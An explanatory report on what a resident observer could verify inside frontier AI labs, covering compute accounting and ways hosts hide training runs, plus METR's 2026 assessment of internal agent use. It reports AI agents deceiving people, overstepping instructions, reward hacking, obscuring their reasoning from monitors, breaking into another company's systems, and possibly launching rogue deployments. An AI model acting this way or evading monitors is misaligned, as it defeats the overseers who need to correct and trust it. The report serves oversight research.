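# What a resident observer could learn inside a frontier AI lab

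## What a resident observer is and what there is to know about a lab

A resident observer is an outside expert who works at a site for weeks or longer to watch and report, but has no power to run anything there. Nuclear plants and large banks in the United States have observers of roughly this kind. For thirteen years, American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). The idea has now reached frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

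How much an outsider could learn inside a frontier AI lab depends largely on the host, the company or state that owns the site and decides what the observer may see. The hard case is an observer from a rival or allied state. The host has a reason to be open, because it wants the observer's government to believe what it says about its AI work. But it also knows that government would like to have its methods.

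### Who might send one

Regulators have used resident observers the longest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and bank examiners stay permanently on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. Some inspectors can do more than observe. A slaughterhouse, for example, may not slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present. AI law requires much less so far. Illinois, for instance, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor once a year.

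Independent evaluators have gained more access. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks inside Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work within the developer and have access to some internal systems, staff and documents. Evaluators ask for employee-like access, meaning access comparable to that of staff who do similar work at the developer. OpenAI has since hosted METR too, and in November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that those terms fell short of employee-like access. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that in early December AI labs agreed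 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over a hundred signatories, calls for embedded evaluators that are not owned by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and are not paid according to what they find. An observer from a rival state would easily meet these conditions, but nobody would consider that observer neutral.

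States that check on each other usually send their own people, though. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements. Of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, 58 rely on inspectors from the parties themselves. Agreements among many states give the job to a treaty body or another outside organization about half the time. If the United States and China ever made a deal about AI labs, precedent suggests that the observers would be American and Chinese officials.

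As of early December 2026, no foreign state is publicly known to have had an observer resident in a frontier lab. A spy on the payroll wouldn't count, because the host never agreed to the arrangement. Britain has come closest. Its government's AI Security Institute tests American models before release. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing to Mythos, the model Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute's staff test models rather than observe the lab, and they work from offices in London.

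Even that access is fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel companies to share anything and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes an unnamed US official as saying the reason was that "they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed itself, according to the Telegraph reporting in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). An allied observer would therefore need the continued consent of both the company and its government.

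Rival countries have agreed to less. After their September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese leaders announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. Wu (2026) does not mention inspectors in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. For now, placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's labs is a proposal, made in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

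### Offices and data centres

A frontier lab is spread across at least two places. Its researchers and managers work and meet in offices, while its chips sit in data centres that are often in another state or country and often run by another firm. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so an observer who wanted to visit a data centre might need permission from a company that is not party to the agreement.

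*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats inspections of data centres and of developers separately. At a data centre, inspectors would gauge the size of the site and check the hardware. At the developer, they would interview people, audit documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) adds counting chips and examining them for tampering to the data centre inspection.

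An observer stationed in either a lab's office or its data centre can't see what happens in the other. On the data-centre floor, a rack that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors there would probably need chips that keep some form of activity log to catch a forbidden training run. An observer in the office may hear about the run every day without seeing the chips.

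The compute log connects the office to the building that houses the computing cluster. Compute is the processing work that goes into training or running a model, and the log records which jobs the cluster ran, on how many chips, for how long and for whom. An observer in the office could read the log with the host's permission, but would be relying on the host's record of a building they are not in.

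### Four kinds of fact

The scale of training runs is the easiest to state as a number. A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve a model on many chips. People usually measure its scale in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the useful speed of each, times the running time. An observer might ask how many FLOP the company's largest run of the past year took. The answer matters legally in Europe. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* explains that the AI Act's safety requirements normally bind any frontier company that used at least 10^25 FLOP to train a model it deploys there. In 2024, the most powerful models took about that much. Today, 20,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach that total in under six days.

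An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies publish some results when they release a model, so someone inside would do better to ask what the tests showed on earlier checkpoints, which nobody outside has seen. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment of its training, and behaviour can change a lot between one and the next. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, where the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be facing a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stretch of training. Such remarks appear in the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers. A model can also learn to phrase its reasoning more innocently, and then the final checkpoint shows no obvious problem.

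A company can report a result honestly and still be wrong, so an observer who only records its test results can repeat its mistakes. For example, Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called "Hacker-Opus", although the same checkpoint was strongly inclined to join in a simulated cyberattack.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research and operations. An observer might ask which unreleased model is working on the company's code this week and what it can change without a person's approval. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise at this stage, long before release, and come from a company's procedures as much as from the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into the systems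 of Hugging Face, another AI company, an incident that no test of a finished product would have caught.

Research priorities are what the company plans to do next and how many people and chips it assigns to that work. An observer could ask what share of last quarter's research compute went to getting AI to do AI research by itself. Priorities are the vaguest of the four and probably the one a rival would most like to know. The company can change its plan in one meeting, so a log of past compute use may not show what it will do next.

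Current designs for embedded assessments cover only part of this. Charnock and colleagues would start with how a company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models are aligned, meaning roughly that they pursue what their developers intend. An evaluator with that mandate would learn about the company's research strategy mostly by accident, and the company would try to prevent this. A state's observer would need a different mandate, which would meet more resistance.

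### Four channels, and how a host can narrow them

A host can limit what observers learn before any of them arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends there, a rule meant partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI company or its government could likewise turn down the observers who would understand the most.

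A resident also learns things simply by being present, such as that a team has stopped coming in or that one room fills up at midnight. Charnock and colleagues worry, on the developer's behalf, that evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems outside the agreed scope. The remedies are escorts, locked rooms and a desk well away from unrelated work. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable office that the inspected bank provides, and IAEA inspectors keep to agreed "strategic points", where the state's representatives may accompany them. An observer would notice these restrictions but would learn from them only that the host wants something out of sight. If the host moved a meeting to another building, the observer would probably never know it had taken place.

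By talking to staff, an observer can learn things that nobody has written down. Engineers know which safeguards are unreliable, and over lunch they may mention worries they haven't raised with management. The host can limit these conversations by choosing who is available and having a manager sit in. Often it doesn't need to, because staff censor themselves around a stranger or move sensitive discussion to a channel the stranger can't read. This kind of limit is the hardest to detect, because an abandoned message channel just looks quiet. The observer's best chance of noticing it is to ask several people the same question and check whether their answers fit each other and the documents.

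The records an observer could read include incident reports, test results, logs of what AI agents did, board minutes and the compute log. Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some of these, since documents that a company shares may later come out in court. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An observer can ask about a blacked-out paragraph, but won't know to ask about a document the lab never listed. A company that knows when a reviewer is coming also has time to choose what goes in the file, which is harder to keep up when the observer is there permanently.

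Using or querying systems is the strongest channel because the observer can test a claim without taking anyone's word for it. They might question an unreleased model, or try to get a forbidden action past the software that monitors AI agents. The host can grant read-only access, limit the number of queries, or open only the systems that the agreed task requires. An observer who hits one of these limits knows it at once. But Charnock and colleagues note that if the host sets up a separate environment for testing, it may be difficult to verify that the copy matches what the company really runs. It is also hard to tell when a dashboard leaves out certain projects.

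The host can also log everything the observer opens, and so work out what they suspect.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant any further access an evaluator requests unless they give a specific reason to refuse. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to be open about the access they had. If both rules were in force, an observer could report refusals, but neither rule would help with things the observer didn't know to request.

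### Correct and complete

Suppose a company has a cluster of 100,000 chips and gives the observer a list of its training runs for a 90-day quarter. Run A used 40,000 chips for 60 days, run B used 30,000 for 40 days, and run C used 20,000 for 30 days. The observer checks each run against the log entries the host provides, talks to the engineers and finds every figure correct. But the company also did a run D, on 30,000 chips for 50 days, and left it off the list, so checking A, B and C won't reveal it, however thorough the checks are.

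Everything on the list is true, but something that should be there is missing. Inspectors of nuclear material would call it correct but not complete, terms they have long used for what states declare to them. Completeness is much harder to establish. One log entry can show that a run took place, but showing that no other run took place requires accounting for every chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the challenges of checking any AI agreement.

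The observer in the example could do the arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 chips over 90 days provides 9 million chip-days, and runs A, B and C account for 4.2 million. Of the remaining 4.8 million, run D used 1.5 million, and the rest went to customers' questions, small experiments and idle time. The host could attribute all 4.8 million to customer traffic, and the observer would need the full log to dispute that. If run D took place on a second cluster that the company never mentioned, even the first cluster's full log would show no sign of it.

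Unlike someone reading the list from abroad, a resident can compare it with what they see, and an engineer may mention run D in passing. Evidence of a site that the host has not declared, though, has to come from elsewhere. Remote verification means checking from outside, by satellite, trade records, power data or questions answered at a distance. Instrumented verification uses sensors, seals, cameras or software at the site, so, like a resident, it requires a site that somebody knows about. To rule out hidden projects, the AI Frontiers proposal for inspectors in the labs therefore relies on chip makers' production and sales records to count the chips that exist, subtracts those at declared sites, and looks for the rest with satellite images and electricity data. Wasil and colleagues list some ways to evade such methods, including using older or domestically made chips and putting a data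 centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out.

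## Training-run scale at a large data centre: from outside, from the floor and from the logs

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest AI sites in the world, and outsiders know a fair amount about it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page the research group updates as evidence comes in, put the campus at 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment across eight buildings on 1 November 2026. That powers about a million H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The chips at Abilene are newer and faster, so there are probably about 400,000 of them. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

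OpenAI trains frontier models at Abilene. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*, the company trained one of its earlier models, GPT-5.5, there. An observer who knows where a run took place still needs four numbers to work out its size.

### The formula

Compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × average utilisation × time.

Average utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that turns into useful work. It is well below 100% in practice, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. For example, a run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation for 90 days (7.776 million seconds). It would take 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 27 times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

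These round inputs are realistic but don't describe any real run. NVIDIA reports that a 100,000-chip cluster it set up with OpenAI has completed several large training runs. A peak of 10^15 FLOP per second is about what one H100 reaches in 16-bit arithmetic. The peak is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so an observer who takes it from a data sheet also has to know which number format the run used.

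An error in any input causes a proportional error in the estimate. The same run comes to 1.9 × 10^26 at 25% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%.

| Input | From outside | On the floor | In the compute log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Estimate for the whole site, from cooling equipment, permits and power supply | Exact count for the whole site | Chips assigned to this run |
| Peak speed | Inferred from the reported chip type | Chip model, read off the rack | Number format, if the host records it |
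| Average utilisation | A loose limit from power draw | Nothing | Work done per second, if the host records it |
| Time | Date when each building started up | Whether the racks are on today | Start and end of this run |

### What satellites, permits and power give

Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite and drone images, and checks the estimates against permits and company statements. In September 2025, images showed neat rows of parked cars at Building 1, a sign that construction there had finished, while trucks and construction machinery still stood beside Building 2.

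The method has already gone wrong once at Abilene. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI assumed they were running from the start of April. Then Oracle posted that only 200 megawatts were in operation. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction, which moved the date to late May. For three weeks the public estimate had been about double the real capacity. Part of the November figure is a projection. Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8, so Epoch AI assumed they would take about as long as Building 3.

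Even a perfect estimate of this kind gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run. If every chip at Abilene worked on one run for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the total would be about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. An analyst abroad could therefore rule out anything much bigger, which might be enough to check compliance with a treaty that set a very high limit. But the same campus could pass 10^25 FLOP in about eight hours, so the bound can't show whether a run stayed under a limit at that level.

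Every operation uses energy, so power draw can be used to estimate utilisation, though Wasil and colleagues expect the estimates to be only coarse. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how coarse in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They model power as (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead, where overhead covers cooling, idle chips and the like. A meter measures only the total. The host controls the energy per operation, because it depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values the chip is multiplying. Many low-energy operations can therefore draw exactly the same power as a few high-energy ones.

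Suppose a host declares work that fills half of a machine's capacity, and each declared operation could plausibly cost between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy. The host runs it at 1.0. An inspector has to allow for 1.5, so the difference is free energy for hidden work. If hidden operations cost 0.5 units each, the host can hide as many operations as it declared, and the meter reading still looks honest. (These numbers are invented.)

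Kimpson and colleagues then measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full-speed capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can run in a faster format. It assumes that every range falls in the cheater's favour at once, which may not be possible in practice. A schedule they designed to keep the energy total unchanged still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. A power reading alone is therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place.

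### What a walk on the floor adds

An observer inside the building could have settled the question about Buildings 3 and 4 in an afternoon. The observer could also read the hardware model off the equipment and count the chips easily, since Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks hold 72 each and 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive. At Abilene the observer would need permission from both Oracle and OpenAI.

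Counting racks doesn't show which are training and which are serving users, because the same equipment does both. NVIDIA says OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200 NVL72 systems, and the operator can switch a rack between the two jobs in software, without anyone touching it.

An observer can confirm by eye that a machine is off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires the host to power down chips when other checks can't give enough assurance about what they are doing, and requires on-site inspectors or another approved method to verify that they stay off.

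Counting racks on the floor is less useful when a run spans several sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second campus, 20 kilometres from Abilene, that is projected to have 3.6 million H100-equivalents but had no computing power online in July 2026. If OpenAI one day trains a model across both, an observer at Abilene could count every rack there correctly and still see only a fraction of the run. A host trying to hide a run could split it among much smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that clusters of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a state breaking a treaty would probably do it that way.

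Reinforcement learning also makes a training run's scale harder to judge. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. The model therefore writes much of its own training data. Chips do the same work to write an attempt as to answer a user, and this work can take up a large share of the compute. It can also happen in a different building, because attempts and grades are small files compared with what chips exchange when they update a model together. The run's total may or may not include this work, depending on the definition, so two honest people could give quite different figures for the same model.

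### Six layers, and where a person fits

The compute log would answer most of this, if the host keeps it honestly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, ask how a state could check such records without trusting the host. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle do the whole job alone:

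- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that copy data passing between chips
- analogue sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. A resident observer fits most naturally with interviews and whistleblowing, which Baker and colleagues consider relatively simple to start, though they are unclear on how well these work. They expected hosts to be able to get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress. Since then, sensors have advanced the most.

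### Telling training from other work

In a large training run, the chips compute, exchange results and compute again about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Serving users produces no such regular cycle, because requests start and finish all the time.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this cycle even as it speeds up and slows down. It needs only a power meter on the facility's supply that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of unhidden training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight ways of hiding they tried, only one beat the detector: varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. That hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such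 runs. In small-scale training, this method also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result. If that held at large scale, the 2.7 × 10^26 run above would need roughly 5 to 10 × 10^26.

The data came from a model of a data centre, and the meter picks up any load with a similar cycle, whether or not it is training. Chips that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning wouldn't show the cycle, so this method would probably miss them.

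Sensors on individual chips give more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and told training apart from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, and a detector hardened against disguises caught at least 99% of training under three of them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses nine counters already built into the chips, including temperature and memory use, read once a second. This needs no new equipment, but the host controls the hardware that produces the readings.

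Both approaches depend on examples of cheating that the inspector thought of in advance. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current an H200 drew during permitted work, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among normal use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

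The monitor fails badly, however, if the host tampers with the recordings that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still caught ordinary training, so testing it with that didn't expose the problem. A resident beside the rack couldn't tell that the host was running training during the recording. Inspectors would do better to make the recordings on their own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, although the recordings must then match the host's chips closely enough.

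Network traffic offers a cruder test that may be harder to cheat. Chips that train together exchange huge amounts of data, while sending text to users takes very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Each group could still serve users but couldn't usefully join a large training run. This requires physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to the host's code, and a resident could check the cables. However, the host would have to accept a permanent limit on what its cluster can do, and the groups could still generate attempts for use in reinforcement learning.

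As of 2026, sensors work on one chip in the laboratory and on a whole building in simulation. How well they would work in a hall with 50,000 chips is still a guess.

### Re-running pieces of a logged run

If the host has logged a run, an inspector can check it by repeating small parts. *SciCheck* (2026), a system meant to catch scientists who invent results, shows the steps:

1. The host divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves a checkpoint from the start, a list of the data used, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) at the end.
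2. It publishes a hash of these files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them.
3. Only then does a random number, which nobody could have predicted, pick the segments to check.
4. The inspector loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the segment with the same data, and compares the resulting weights with the ones that the host saved.

The order matters. If the host knew the chosen segments in advance, it could prepare those honestly and invent the rest.

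The chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of segments that are false and k is the number of checks. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks give a 95% chance of catching one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for network records. If 0.1% of the records are misreported, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding the misreporting.

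Repeating one minute of a training run on 100,000 chips takes 1,667 chip-hours. A separate cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do this in about 100 minutes, if it can handle the model efficiently. Sixty such checks would take a little over four days, which is feasible.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem. The inspector's cluster needs the host's checkpoints, data and code, the things a company would least like a rival state to have. Scher and Thiergart would therefore use a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call a tall order.

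*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that reduces how much a lab needs to hand over. It writes a signed record of every training step, in which each entry depends on the one before, and replays a random sample of steps during the run. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, it slowed training by at most 19%.

Baker and colleagues caution that a host may be able to fake segments that pass a partial re-run, so inspectors need further tests to detect such fakes. Re-running also can't reveal a run the host never declared, such as run D in the earlier example.

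### Records that are hard to alter

Chips could keep the record. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job, naming the code and data behind a model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of all the technical options. But they don't trust the chips in use now, because hackers have repeatedly broken such features and manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

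The other place to record is the network. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes, and the inspector receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data and must produce any piece the inspector later asks for, in a facility that protects the host's secrets. If the host has altered that piece, the hash won't match. An optical splitter lets the host see exactly what goes to the inspector.

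The device makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, provided somebody watches for other cables and for people carrying drives. A resident could sensibly do that job. The device doesn't stop the secret run itself. As of June 2026 it was a design, and Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Doctored logs

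Without any of this, the host can edit the compute log, which is a file on its own computers. Even a signed record that nobody can change later may have been falsified when it was written.

In the earlier example, an observer who has counted the racks, or who has the chip maker's sales records, knows that the cluster had 9 million chip-days in the quarter. Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" for checking a log against such a total. Because of this check, the host can't hide run D just by deleting its 1.5 million chip-days from the log and has to replace them with false entries.

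It could list the chips as idle, but the electricity meter would show far more use than idle machines need. A modern chip with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 2 kilowatts at full load, going by Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, so Run D's 30,000 chips would use up to 74 gigawatt-hours in 50 days.

The host could instead add run D's chip-days to run A's. Only 0.9 million of the 2.4 million chip-days listed for run A would then be its own work, and its utilisation would appear to be 13% instead of the true 35%. Baker and colleagues list unnecessarily slow declared work as a sign of hidden computing, and an inspector who has re-run a few segments knows how fast the work should go.

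The best cover story for a training run is that the machines are serving customers. That would explain the electricity use and the busy racks, and nobody expects customer traffic to follow a schedule. To question this story, inspectors would need either power data showing the once-a-second rhythm of training or a count of the text that left the building. Oracle's bills to OpenAI might show how much capacity OpenAI rented, but probably not what it ran.

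The people who work on a large training run are a further check on its logs, because many of them would have to keep quiet about a false one. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models. They expect this check to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Even combined, the checks leave room for hidden work. When inspectors can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and under the tightest other restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden work that a power meter can't exclude falls from 1.16 to 0.059 times capacity. If their A100 results carried over, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, could still run about 4.6 × 10^25 hidden operations in 90 days. At 35% utilisation, run D would need almost exactly that.

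All of this concerns a site that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only about 15% of the total in specific large data centres. It suggests that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would pass 10^25 FLOP in 33 days at 35% utilisation.

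## What METR learned about AI use inside four companies in early 2026

Satellite images and power meters can put bounds on estimates of how much computing a company does, but they don't show what its staff do with the models. Once a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from customer complaints, researchers' tests and news stories, even without the company's help. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Outsiders can't reliably find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them, and laws requiring companies to report internal use are still new.

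Internal systems may also change so fast that a correct account of how a company uses AI in February is wrong by April. Released models have names and version numbers because customers want them to behave the same from month to month. Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change more continuously, because staff can keep retraining them on company data and connecting them to other tools without pausing for a release.

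### What internal deployment involves

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, examines what an internally deployed system can do, who may use it and what for.

An internal system can differ a lot from the public version. In research, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to read and change the company's code and run the result on its chips. At the extreme, it could edit the software that trains its successor or monitors its own behaviour. Stix and colleagues were describing what was plausible, and knew of no public evidence about the permissions companies actually gave their internal systems.

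The users may be the whole company, a few teams or only its leaders, and increasingly they are other AI systems. The work ranges from helping an employee with a document to doing the job of an entire team.

Stix and colleagues found only a few public examples of models that stayed inside a company for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more models internal in future, since a model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer than the income from selling access to it.

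They worried most that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could help build the next model, or that a small group inside a company could gain enormous power from AI that nobody outside knew about.

Stix and colleagues propose that a company test models for scheming before staff use them, write rules on who may use which system, and set up a board and a dedicated team to oversee internal use. The company would also tell selected government agencies about each system's abilities, test results and safeguards, and draw up emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. This could keep a friendly government informed without anyone on site, though the government would be relying on the company's own account.

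*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) sorts the information that companies should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. By then METR had asked four companies about the first three.

### Four companies answer questions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. An agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A rogue deployment might run on company chips that everyone believes are idle.

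Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Users of commercial products often see only a tidied summary.

The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire. Charnock and colleagues report in their work on embedded assessments that METR designed the questions, which covered the models' capabilities, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. The answers included nonpublic information. METR also collected data on how fast each company was progressing, and the companies told it privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

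METR also interviewed staff. An Anthropic employee described the company's main defence against reward hacking, in which a model games the grading of a task instead of doing it. The company makes its training environments, the practice tasks that models learn from, harder to game.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR says no earlier outside evaluation had involved as much direct access or editorial independence.

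METR also lists the weak points of the arrangement. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without METR telling anyone, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named started and dropped out. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it cut some interesting supporting details without saying so. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the public report doesn't show which of the four monitored its agents worst.

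### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence, and its *Progress Report* (2026), a summary of its work from March to June, explains the basis for each part.

In assessing the agents' means, METR found that they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR could establish much of this itself, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The companies' accounts of how they used agents added evidence from real work.

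On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR depended more on the companies for this part of its assessment. It drew on published incidents and cheating in its own tests, but it also used incidents the companies had reported privately and examined what their training methods rewarded.

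In assessing opportunity, METR judged that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

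### One researcher at Anthropic

During the same period, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had started the placement as a one-off, separately from the risk report. The researcher had access to internal systems, and METR says his task was to test some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring, some of which METR thought would have been hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

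METR included the results in the Frontier Risk Report, next to the information Anthropic had supplied. But his job was to test safeguards, not to check Anthropic's answers to the questionnaire. He also saw only Anthropic, and METR had no comparable test of its own for Google, Meta or OpenAI.

### What METR could check from a distance

The questionnaire worked well for collecting descriptions of which models a company's staff use, what they use them for, and how the company is supposed to monitor them. METR covered four companies this way in about a month. Placing a researcher in each would have been harder, since few organisations are qualified to do this work.

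Because METR could also use the models, it could test some of what the companies told it. For example, it had information about the design of each company's most capable model, and said this design made long step-by-step reasoning impossible unless the model wrote it down. METR tested models on four benchmarks without any written reasoning. If a model had done just as well that way, there would have been reason to doubt that monitors could learn much from reading its reasoning.

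Other answers were harder to test, including the companies' statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A model trained to write reassuring reasoning could fool a monitor that reads it. METR ran experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, but these can't show what happened in training. An honest company could also be wrong about this. Charnock and colleagues note that a configuration error can reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Someone with access to the training records could look for such errors, but neither the questionnaire nor the placement was designed for that.

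### What needed someone inside

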